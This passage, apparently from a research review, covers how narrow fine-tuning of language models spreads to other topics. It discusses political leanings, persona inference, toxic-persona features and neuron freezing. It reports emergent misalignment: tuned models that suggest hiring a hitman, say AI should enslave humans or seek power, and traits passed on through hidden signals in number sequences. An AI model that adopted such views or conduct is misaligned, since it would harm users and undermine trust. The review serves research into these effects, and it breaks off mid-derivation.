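On economics itself, the two methods came out almost level. Across the ten main categories outside economics, the result depends on the direction of the data:

| Direction of the economics data | Fine-tuned | Few-shot prompted | Amplification |
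|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.04 |

Graham and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning shifts answers across topics more than prompting does. For the left-leaning data, however, prompting reproduced more than three-quarters of the shift from fine-tuning. For the right-leaning data, it reproduced almost none, and on criminal justice it moved the answers 0.11 to the left while fine-tuning moved them 0.31 to the right.

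The starting model's own leanings could explain the difference. If GPT-4.1 leans left by default, a prompt that makes it opinionated may bring out left-leaning views on topics the examples don't cover. Left-leaning examples would add to this tendency, and right-leaning examples would counteract it. The classical-music prompt fits this explanation, since it moved the model left on criminal justice without changing its lean on music. Testing a prompt with balanced economics examples on the same unrelated topics would check this directly.

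Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the effects of fine-tuning. It would have given a trainer with left-leaning economics data a reasonable indication of the shift. With right-leaning data, the trainer would have seen almost no change outside economics when prompting, but fine-tuning would then have moved the model right in all ten categories. Prompting also failed to predict the effect of the wellness-magazine data, even on food questions like those in the training set, where it raised the credulity score by 0.05 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.47.

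Two models can also have similar averages but differ widely on individual answers. Graham and colleagues applied their method to data from another team, which had trained GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious and then tested it for 20 related attitudes. On average, the fine-tuned model showed these attitudes in 31.5 percent of cases and the few-shot prompted model in 27.4 percent. But the prompted model expressed a wish for more power in 87 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the fine-tuned model. The prompted model approved of AI systems improving themselves in 50 percent of cases, compared with 94 percent for the fine-tuned model.

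### Did the models become ideologues?

The simplest explanation of the economics results is that right-leaning data makes the model consistently right-wing. If so, the model should move right on every topic and produce hard-right material more readily, but not hard-left material. Balanced data should then have no effect.

Right-leaning academic training raised the model's score on the hard-left prompts from 0.11 to 0.31, close to the left-leaning model's 0.37. A shift to conservative views doesn't explain this well, since a committed conservative would be unlikely to write revolutionary arguments so readily. The training may instead have weakened the restraint that the starting model had learned, making it more likely to comply with prompts of any kind.

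The academic voice again seems to be part of the reason. In the chatbot style, training on right-leaning economics raised the hard-right score to 0.29 but the hard-left score only to 0.14, and left-leaning economics had the reverse effect, so these two models do look like partisans. Perhaps a model with an academic persona will argue for either side as an intellectual exercise. Fine-tuning alone is not enough to cause the effect, because training on accurate food-safety answers raised both scores only to 0.15. But the hard-left scores are based on three answers per prompt, and Graham and colleagues did not include this set in their later rerun.

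That rerun did change the comparison with the balanced model. In the original test, the balanced and right-leaning academic models tied at 0.28 on the hard-right prompts, which suggested the right-leaning content had added nothing. The rerun used five answers per prompt and a reversed scale, on which 1 is safe. The starting model scored 0.86, the balanced model 0.71 and the right-leaning model 0.60. Balanced training therefore accounted for over half of the increase in extremity, and the right-leaning content for the rest.

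Graham and colleagues think the balanced model drifted right because even balanced economics has right-leaning implications. It may instead have moved right because it started on the left and learned to give both sides equal weight. The starting model scored 0.54 on economics questions, slightly left of the midpoint, and the balanced model scored 0.50. Gemma 3 also fits this explanation. It started at 0.58 across the unrelated topics, and balanced training brought it to 0.52, while right-leaning training brought it only to 0.54.

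By the judge's scores, Gemma moved less far right after training on right-leaning economics than after training on balanced economics. The two-option test gave the opposite order. Gemma's share of left-coded choices started at 39 percent and fell to 32 percent with balanced training or 21 percent with right-leaning training. For GPT-4.1, measuring from the balanced model instead of the starting model reduces the rightward shift from 0.20 to about 0.15 and increases the leftward shift from 0.19 to about 0.25.

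The classical-music model's answers shifted 0.19 to the right on personal relationships, but 0.08 to the left on the environment and 0.10 to the left on politics outside the West. Together, these shifts resemble the views of a familiar type of person, the cultured professor who is old-fashioned about manners and worried about nature, rather than those of a consistent conservative.

The models' answers changed much less on survey questions than in free-form responses. On OpinionsQA, the Pew questions described earlier, each model's score is its match with Democrats minus its match with Republicans. The starting model scored +0.05, compared with +0.01 after right-leaning economics training and +0.07 after left-leaning training. Only the country-music model ended up clearly closer to Republicans, at −0.06. On the questions about race in America, the left- and right-leaning economics models scored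 almost the same, at 0.00 and +0.01. The country-music model scored −0.01 on them, even though half of its answers to the open questions were extreme. Either this score is too coarse to detect the change on that topic, or the training changed how the model writes about race much more than which survey option it picks.

One result suggests that these shifts come from word association rather than belief. Graham and colleagues asked their models to make 160 choices about physical direction, such as which way to turn at a fork or whether to stir clockwise. The starting model picked the right-hand, clockwise or similar option 47 percent of the time. Right-leaning models did so 54 to 55 percent of the time, and left-leaning models 39 to 42 percent. Real conservatives have no known preference for turning right. Choices between east and west, words that aren't linked to politics the way "left" and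 "right" are, didn't change.

In presenting the work, Graham and colleagues said that they don't yet know the mechanism, but that the models seem to adopt specific personas "instead of becoming purely right-wing". Their reading of individual outputs supports this. The right-leaning economics model agreed with claims about race when they sounded academic, but it resisted conspiracy theories. The pseudoscience model agreed with claims from both the left and the right, as long as they were framed as challenges to the mainstream.

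A persona explains the mixed results better than an ideology does, but it is also easier to fit after the fact, because one can imagine a person with almost any combination of opinions. A stricter test would be to predict the persona's opinions before training.

### Sports teams

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, predicted that training a model to prefer coastal teams would make it more liberal, and training it to prefer Southern teams would make it more conservative. People in the United States associate the coasts with liberal politics and the South with conservative politics, so the model's politics should shift if it can infer a speaker's region from a favourite team and the speaker's politics from the region.

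Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 32B on 98 coastal examples and another on 99 Southern examples. Every example was a question about a favourite sports team, with a team's name as the answer. Each model then rated nine political items from 0 to 9, such as its support for gay marriage, for immigration and for each party. Terry had fixed the questions in advance and read the ratings from the probabilities each model assigned to the digits.

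Both tuned models changed in similar ways, and neither had a clear overall political lean. The starting model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while both tuned models sometimes rated theirs at 1. Both often rated their support for Immigration and Customs Enforcement at 0, compared with the starting model's 5. Both also became more favourable to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one.

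Many of these ratings were probably not opinions in any useful sense. When Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual answers, the models sometimes defended the answers, but they also contradicted them, changed the subject or produced nonsense. In explaining a low rating for gay marriage, one model called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal model was incoherent more often than the Southern one.

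Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to state preferences. The starting model usually denies having any, while every training example names a favourite without hesitation. The wider spread of ratings could also be noise from a damaged model. A third model, trained to name favourite colours or vegetables, could help separate these explanations from an effect of sport or region. With nine questions and one training run per dataset, the experiment could easily miss a small difference between the two models.

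Terry's result shows why opposed datasets are useful. Without the coastal model, a researcher could have compared the Southern model only with the starting model and mistaken the large changes in its political answers for the politics of the South. The economics results hold up under the same comparison, because the left- and right-leaning models moved in opposite directions after training on the same 200 questions. Learning to state opinions can't account for that difference, although it may account for some of what the two models have in common, such as higher scores on both sets of extreme prompts.

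### Training on real survey answers

All of these datasets present one consistent type of speaker. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) used data from a whole population instead. It fine-tuned models on the distribution of Americans' answers to Pew questions about a single topic, such as religion, and tested them on the other topics. With one exception, every combination of training and test topics brought the model closer to real public opinion. The paper measured closeness by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move between answer options, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the public's.

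The effect on other topics was an improvement here. The models may have learned how opinions on religion go together with opinions on family life or politics. They may also have learned something simpler, which is to spread their probability across several options. Prompted models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, while the public is divided, so a model that spreads its probability will match the public better on any topic, even if it has learned nothing new about that topic.

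The shift also stayed within the format of the training data. The models, trained only to choose a letter, showed no discernible change in their free-form answers. Graham and colleagues trained models on paragraphs instead, and found large changes in free-form answers but small ones on the survey.

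## Why training favours a broad change over a narrow one

Two hundred right-leaning answers about economics fit both a narrow rule, "answer economics questions from the right", and a broad one, "answer as the kind of person who writes like this". A model that has learned the narrow rule should answer questions about prisons as it did before, while one that has learned the broad rule should answer them as a free-market economist probably would. The leading explanation for why the viewpoint spreads to other topics is that training tends to produce the broad rule, because the starting model already represents many kinds of speaker and has little that corresponds to a viewpoint confined to one topic.

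### What the examples leave open

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a loss, the sum of −log p(y | x) over the training questions x and their answers y. If every question is about economics, the model's answers about prisons don't affect the loss. Two sets of weights that give the same economics answers have the same loss, even if one also gives conservative answers about everything else. Which set training reaches therefore depends on the starting model and on how training changes it.

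Bayes' rule gives one way to picture this. Treat the starting model as a mixture of possible speakers, and each training answer as evidence about which of them is speaking. Then compare a consistent conservative with someone who is conservative only about economics:

P(consistent | data) / P(economics only | data) = [P(data | consistent) / P(data | economics only)] × [P(consistent) / P(economics only)]

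Both people would write the same economics answers, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. If the starting model assigns consistent conservatives twenty times the probability of the other kind of person, that ratio is still twenty after any number of economics examples.

The examples change the odds that the answers come from a conservative economist rather than the ordinary assistant. Suppose the economist is 1.1 times as likely as the assistant to give each answer. Five such answers raise the odds by a factor of 1.6, and 200 raise them by a factor of about 190 million. This may be why finance advice with a faint slant shifted GPT-4.1 so far, and why five examples in a prompt often had less effect than 200 in training. Fine-tuning isn't really Bayesian inference, and the answers in a dataset aren't independent, so the numbers only illustrate how weak evidence accumulates.

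Two rival explanations also predict changes outside the training topic. Fine-tuning may weaken the restraint that a model learned in safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It may also strengthen associations between words, without any inference about who is speaking. For the tenants' charity that wants support for a rent cap, the explanations predict different answers about policing:

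| Explanation | Answers about policing after training on rent |
|---|---|
| Narrow rule | The same as before |
| Inferred persona | Closer to the views of people who argue for rent caps |
| Lost restraint | More extreme in whichever direction the question invites |
| Word association | Changed where the question contains words linked to the training text |

More than one of these can be true of the same model.

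### Old bird names and insecure code

Training data without opinions is a cleaner test of persona inference than political data. Graham and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which training on outdated bird names shifted the identity that a model's answers suggested. The names have no political content, but they make it natural to guess that the writer lived in another century.

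The best-studied case involves computer code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked for its thoughts on AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

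The tuned model gave harmful answers of this kind 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the starting model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means conduct that conflicts with what people want from the model. Their main test has only eight questions, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

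In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The answers were identical in both insecure-code datasets, but they implied different things about their author. Someone who slips a flaw into a customer's program is probably dishonest, while someone who supplies a flawed example on request is being helpful. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers.

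A trainer could run the same control on political data by putting a request for the case a free-market economist would make before each right-leaning economics answer. If persona inference causes the spread, the model's answers about prisons should then change much less. None of the datasets that Graham and colleagues built has such a version.

The broad change appeared after the narrow one, and both then continued to grow. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, every ten training steps. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in the security of their code before step 40, but in their preference for harmful answers only after about step 40. So a trainer could not have kept the coding habit and avoided the broad change simply by stopping early.

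### A feature for a toxic persona

If training strengthens a kind of speaker that the starting model already represents, the change should be visible in the model's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for this change in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text.

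Researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, as well as on insecure code. Each of these datasets caused broad misalignment, and matching sets of good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This difference may come from the scoring, which set aside satirical or absurd answers as incoherent. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those answers.

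The researchers then used 44 test prompts to compare the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most and tried steering with each, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's internal activity while it writes. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly, and the strongest of these responds to text that the researchers describe as a toxic persona. Adding that feature to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

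Steering also worked on the original model, so fine-tuning did not have to build the toxic persona from nothing. Experiments with reinforcement learning support this conclusion, because a reward is a single number, whereas example answers may carry traces of the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for inaccurate answers in a narrow area, and it still became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or AntiGPT, but did so much less often when the model was rewarded for accurate answers.

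The steering results show that these features can cause and reduce the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the features are personas. The researchers selected the ten features because they steered misalignment, and chose the persona label by inspecting the texts that activate the feature most. A feature for hostile or cynical writing might behave much the same way. Graham and colleagues also leave the search for a persona inside their economics models to future work, so there is no matching result for political tuning.

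### Why the broad change can be easier

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that changing persona is the easier solution for the model.

An invented example shows how "easier" could work. Suppose that a model's political lean on topic t is

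sₜ = a·g + hₜ

where g is a general lean that all topics share, hₜ is a lean specific to the topic, and a is how strongly the general lean affects each answer. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the loss. Training on tax therefore changes g by an amount proportional to a, and h for tax by an amount proportional to 1. The change in g moves the tax answers by a² and the change in h moves them by 1. Only the general part affects answers about prisons, which move by this fraction of the shift on tax:

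a² / (a² + 1)

The answers about prisons move half as far as those about tax if a is 1, and 90 percent as far if a is 3. When a is 3, the model could reach the same tax answers by changing only h, but h would have to move about three times as far as the two quantities move together, and nothing in the training data favours that larger change.

The GPT-3.5 results of Chen and colleagues roughly match this example with a strong general lean. Training on other political topics moved the model's economy score 81 to 94 percent as far as training on the economy itself did, which corresponds to a value of *a* between 2 and 4. Their scoring had a ceiling, so the true values may be lower.

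### Looking for a general political lean

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* looked for such a shared component in four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. It examined neurons, the small units in a model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron has an activation, a number that changes from token to token.

For each of the six topics in IdeoINST, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They ran both copies on the same text and scored every neuron i by how much its activation a differed between them:

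Sᵢ = √( mean over tokens of [aᵢ(right copy) − aᵢ(left copy)]² )

Each topic's list contained the top 5 percent of neurons for that topic. Neurons on all six lists, about 4.35 percent of all neurons, were labelled "general political neurons". The rest of each list, about 0.65 percent of all neurons, were labelled "topic-specific" neurons.

These shares add up to 5 percent because the researchers chose that cut-off, so they don't show that 5 percent of the model deals with politics. The main finding is the overlap between the lists. About 87 percent of the neurons on a typical list were on all six, while six random lists would share almost none. Some of this overlap may still be unrelated to politics, because certain neurons might differ a lot between any two fine-tuned copies. Comparing copies tuned to write formally and informally would show how many neurons do.

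To check that the neurons affect answers, the researchers used activation patching, copying the neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the untuned one as it wrote. Copying the general neurons moved answers to the right on every topic. Copying the neurons specific to one topic moved answers on that topic and had little effect on the others. The general set is nearly seven times as large, which could account for some of its wider effect, but size alone wouldn't explain why the topic-specific neurons mainly affect their own topic. Most of the neurons are in the model's top layers, close to where it chooses the next word, so they may affect partisan vocabulary as much as opinions.

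### Freezing the general neurons

The same paper tried to make training take the narrow route. Its method, InhibitFT, blocks changes to the output weights and biases of the general neurons during fine-tuning and lets the rest of the model change as usual. The researchers measured the unwanted spread as

R = √( mean over the five other topics of [tuned score − starting score]² )

where an LLM judge's labels put each score between −1 (left) and 1 (right). These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after right-leaning training:

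| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The paper describes this as a reduction of 20.6 percent, which is the absolute drop in R, from about 0.63 to 0.42. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, the spread fell by about a third. Science hardly improved. For the two Qwen models, the reported reductions of almost 20 percent are also absolute drops, and the relative drops are 35 and 38 percent. For Llama 3.2 3B, the paper reports 20.3 percent, but its results give an absolute drop of 0.15, which is a relative drop of 40 percent.

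Single runs seem to be noisy. Freezing random neurons should have had little effect, but it raised the spread from race by 0.20, as much as the average reduction from freezing the general neurons. The direction of that reduction is more certain, because the spread fell in all 24 combinations of model and topic.

Answers on the training topic still shifted about as much as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. So a narrower solution existed, and training reached it once the researchers had blocked part of the broad one. This is consistent with a broad political change being easier but not necessary.

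Two-thirds of the spread remained, however, and freezing more neurons increased it. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 25 percent brought the average for Llama 3.1 8B back up to 0.58. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* attributes this to poorer separation of general neurons from topic-specific ones. But the larger frozen set includes every neuron in the smaller one, so the spread must have come back through other parts of the model. Freezing a neuron's output weights also doesn't fix its activation, which still changes when earlier layers change. The general lean, if there is one, isn't only in these neurons.

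The experiment also does not show what the general lean is. It could be a persona, a left–right scale or a store of partisan phrases, because any of these would produce overlapping lists of neurons.

### Lost restraint and word association

Emergent misalignment seems to involve more than a loss of safety training. Betley and colleagues tested models given "jailbreak" tuning, which directly removes safety training by teaching a model to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

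Models without safety training are an even more direct test, since they have none to lose. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had not been trained as an assistant. That result is less clear because the fine-tuned model answered every question with code. The researchers had to present their questions as part of a web-programming task, and some malicious answers were hard to distinguish from insecure code.

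Restraint still seems to limit misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained versions of o3-mini with reinforcement learning, those without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard version. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes features that reduce misalignment when strengthened but have limited ability to cause it when weakened. These features behave more like a safeguard than a persona. Fine-tuning could both strengthen a toxic persona and weaken this safeguard.

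A loss of restraint may contribute more to the political results than to the insecure-code ones. It could explain why Graham and colleagues' right-leaning academic economics model also wrote more extreme left-wing material. In their tests, five insecure-code examples in a prompt did not reproduce broad misalignment, and they suggest that prompting can't override safety training. But five examples may be too few to imply a malicious speaker, so this result fits either explanation.

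Word association is the simplest explanation of the right-leaning models' preference for right turns, and Betley and colleagues found something similar with numbers. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it write number sequences, which often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. Models trained on these sequences, with the instruction removed, gave misaligned answers, mainly when the question's format resembled the training data.

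*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* tested the same idea with more strictly filtered number sequences. The sequences came from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and the researchers removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training on the rest could still cause misalignment, so obvious associations can't be the reason. The result is also hard to explain by persona inference, since a human reader could hardly guess anything about an author from harmless-looking numbers.

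The control in which users asked for insecure code is stronger evidence against the word-association explanation. Both versions used the same code, so any associations that came from the code alone should have spread in both. The spread disappeared when the request made the code innocent, as persona inference predicts.

### Is it a single persona?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a tuned model's misconduct depends a great deal on how a question is worded or formatted, and that it spreads through ordinary generalisation from the training data. If the model had taken on the character of a person with bad intentions, its misconduct should not depend much on wording or format, because such a person has those intentions in most situations.

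Researchers fine-tuned open models on insecure code or on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They used each starting model's activations to measure how far 822 prompts from real chatbot users were from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the starting models.

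The true correlation is probably weaker than that number. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the model layer with the highest correlation, and both choices tend to raise the figure. In the three advice datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a malicious answer. Open-endedness does not explain the pattern for insecure code.

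Changing the format of the training data had a large effect even when the content stayed the same. For example, the researchers turned bad medical advice into computer functions that gave the same advice. Such changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. Betley and colleagues had also found that format mattered in testing, where asking the insecure-code models to answer as Python code made them more misaligned. Similarly, in the survey experiment described earlier, training on letter choices changed a model's survey answers but not its free-form ones.

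Li and colleagues also compared tuned models with models given a system prompt to act evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.75 after training on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from a general change of persona. The second average is misleading, however, because some role-playing models followed the pattern (−0.66 for one) and others reversed it (+0.69 for another).

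Their internal measurements are harder to reconcile with one shared persona. In Olmo 3.1 32B, they extracted the direction in the model's activations most associated with misalignment after each kind of training. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but the one for insecure code was unrelated to the medical one, at −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 percent. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found the toxic-persona feature active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined. The models and methods differ, so either finding may hold only in its own setting.

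Two more papers raise similar doubts. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, report that insecure-code models gave ratings bunched near the top of the scale, quite unlike the ratings of untuned models playing toxic characters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as if the model had switched back to a familiar persona. *An Emergent Mirage* found a similarly quick recovery but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers.

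Even meaningless changes to a prompt could affect how malicious the answers were. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of their test questions, in 200 variations. The average maliciousness of the answers to the same question varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model.

This evidence counts against the idea that the model plays one fixed character everywhere. It counts less against a looser version, in which the model learns about the speaker and the setting together, such as someone who is reckless when people ask for advice. But the looser version is even harder to refute. The distance measure has the advantage of predicting, before any training, where the spread will be strongest. Terry's sports-team experiment did test a persona prediction made in advance, and the results did not support it.

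Distance from the training data may not predict political spread as well as it predicts misconduct. The country-music model's shift was larger on criminal justice than on food, but topics that seem close to a reader may be far apart in the model's activations. Researchers could test this directly on Gemma 3 12B, the open model that Graham and colleagues also tuned. They would measure how far each of the study's 500 questions lies from the training data in the untuned model's activations, then compare those distances with the political shifts after tuning.

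## Why the result overshoots its target

A model can learn the right viewpoint and still express it too strongly. Persona inference can explain why a viewpoint spreads to new topics, but it doesn't explain the exaggeration, since a model that accurately inferred what supporters of rent caps are like should express their views about as strongly as they do. Part of the excess can come from an exaggerated picture of the group that the model had before tuning. Training can add to it when the examples all lean one way, when they contrast opposing answers, or when the reward keeps rising as answers become more partisan.

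### Examples without exceptions

Real partisans disagree with their own side on some issues. Pew Research Center's *Political Polarization in the American Public* describes a scale that measures how often a person's answers fall on the same side across ten questions, on topics such as the social safety net, homosexuality and military strength. According to Pew's *Table 1.1 Ideological Consistency* (2014), only 20 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican were consistently conservative, while 37 percent had mixed views and 10 percent were mostly or consistently liberal. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 23 percent were consistently liberal and 38 percent had mixed views.

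The share of all American adults with mixed views fell from 39 percent in the 2014 table to 32 percent in a later Pew study, according to History News Network's *fewer Americans hold a mix of conservative and liberal views*. But even the most committed partisans still differ from one another. In a November 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found two strongly conservative groups that together make up 21 percent of the public. They share many values, but one takes a harder line on most issues.

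A dataset built for viewpoint tuning usually leaves out the disagreements among people who share an ideology. For *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) collected posts from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and used Llama 3 70B to discard any that didn't fit the intended ideology. Such a filter would probably discard a conservative's post in favour of a higher minimum wage.

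The effect on training is easiest to see with only two possible answers, one leaning right and one leaning left. Let q be the model's probability of the right-leaning answer. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the log-odds of that answer in proportion to

(share of right-leaning answers in the data) − q

Suppose real conservatives give the right-leaning answer 80 percent of the time, and the model gives it with probability q. If the training data matches the conservatives' rate, the push toward that answer is 0.8 − q, which disappears once the model also gives it 80 percent of the time. If every example leans right, the push is 1 − q. It shrinks as q grows but reaches zero only when the model never gives the other answer, so the model keeps becoming more consistent until training ends.

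The missing exceptions are also evidence about the author. If conservative economists departed from the usual line on one question in fifty, a representative sample of 200 answers would contain no departures less than 2 percent of the time. If a model infers the author from such a dataset, a very consistent author is therefore a reasonable inference.

This explains excess consistency better than extreme answers. Training on two hundred mild answers teaches a model to be mild every time, and the Pew scale measures which side people take rather than how strongly they feel. Still, in the survey experiment described earlier, training models on the public's actual mix of answers brought them closer to public opinion. A more direct test would be to put exceptions back into a partisan dataset at the rate surveys find them, then retrain the model.

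### Models that exceed their data

A model's outputs sometimes contain fewer exceptions to a pattern than its training data does. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained an image-recognition model on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. The cook was a man in 33 percent of the training images of cooking, but the model identified the cook as a man in only 16 percent of new ones. For serving food or drink, the share of men fell from 40 to 12 percent.

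Across 212 activities, the imbalance between men and women grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7 points for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70 percent. But fewer than half of the activities showed any increase. Zhao and colleagues call the effect "bias amplification". They compare a model with its training data, whereas we used "amplification" earlier for a comparison of fine-tuning with few-shot prompting.

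The model in this experiment always gave its single best guess. If two-thirds of the cooks in the data are women, "woman" is the best guess whenever a photograph leaves the cook's gender unclear, so the model labels 100 percent of the unclear cases "woman".

A language model normally samples from its probabilities, so it would still name a man a third of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature brings back some of the distortion. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. When a single token decides the answer, a temperature of 0.5 turns a 67 to 33 split into 80 to 20, and one near zero turns it into almost 100 to 0. Some of a tuned model's exaggeration may therefore come from the sampling settings, which testers can check by sampling the same model at a temperature of 1.

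### Learning from opposed answers

Preference training gives a model a different kind of information. An example answer shows how strongly to support a rent cap, while a pair of answers shows only which of the two is better. Direct preference optimisation lowers this loss:

−log σ(β × [gap in the tuned model − gap in the starting model])

The gap is again the difference in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how close the model should stay to the starting model.

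Suppose that training can only make the answers more or less fiery, by multiplying the probability of each answer by exp(w × fieriness) and rescaling. If the preferred answer has a fieriness of 3 and the rejected one a fieriness of 2, the bracket equals w × (3 − 2) = w, so the loss keeps falling as w rises. A pair with levels of 9 and 8 would have the same effect, so the pair can't teach the model that 3 is the right level. The model could learn an upper limit only from pairs in which the fierier answer is the rejected one.

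Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a harmless feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on answers with a chosen number of headings, then counted the headings in the models' replies to new prompts.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
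| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

After being trained to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the model turned almost every word into a heading, even though no answer in its training data had more than three. The control with equal numbers of headings shows that preference training alone doesn't have this effect.

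Gains in answer quality were much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The model can already write more headings, but it probably needs new ability to solve more problems. Making an answer angrier or adding another partisan phrase seems more like adding headings, so political style may also be easy to exaggerate. This is a guess by analogy, because Geng and colleagues didn't measure ideology.

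PoliTune applied preference training to politics. For each social media post, Llama 3 70B wrote a question the post could answer, then a reply from the intended side and a negated version of that reply. In one right-leaning pair, about President Biden's policies, the preferred reply lists their "devastating consequences" and the rejected one praises their effect on millions of Americans. In another pair, about finding reliable sources, the preferred reply recommends Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one recommends the *New York Times* and the BBC.

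The two replies about Biden have almost the same structure, so most of the difference between them is political. They are also far apart politically, with no moderate conservative reply to show where to stop. Agiza and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,800 right-leaning or 2,300 left-leaning pairs, and the models shifted in the intended direction.

The sample answers become more emphatic after preference training. When asked about the death penalty, a model trained on raw social media posts wrote that it shouldn't be an option for the most serious crimes. The model trained on pairs of replies took the same position but called the death penalty morally unjust and added a list of reasons. The contrast between the paired replies may have caused this, but so may the more polished text that Llama 3 70B wrote for the pairs. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have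 to train another model to imitate only the preferred replies.

Neither project measured ideological overshoot. Agiza and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right) and also used the Political Compass, but they didn't compare the models with any real group of people. A score near 20 could therefore mean that a model imitates Truth Social's users accurately or that it exaggerates their views. A suitable experiment would train a model to prefer moderate conservative answers to centrist ones, then check whether its answers are further right than those of real conservatives.

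### Rewards with no natural stopping point

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, and here the mathematics gives the size of the overshoot. Let r(y) be the reward for an answer y, π_ref the starting model's probabilities, π the tuned model's, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the distance from the starting model. To find the best π, define

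π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

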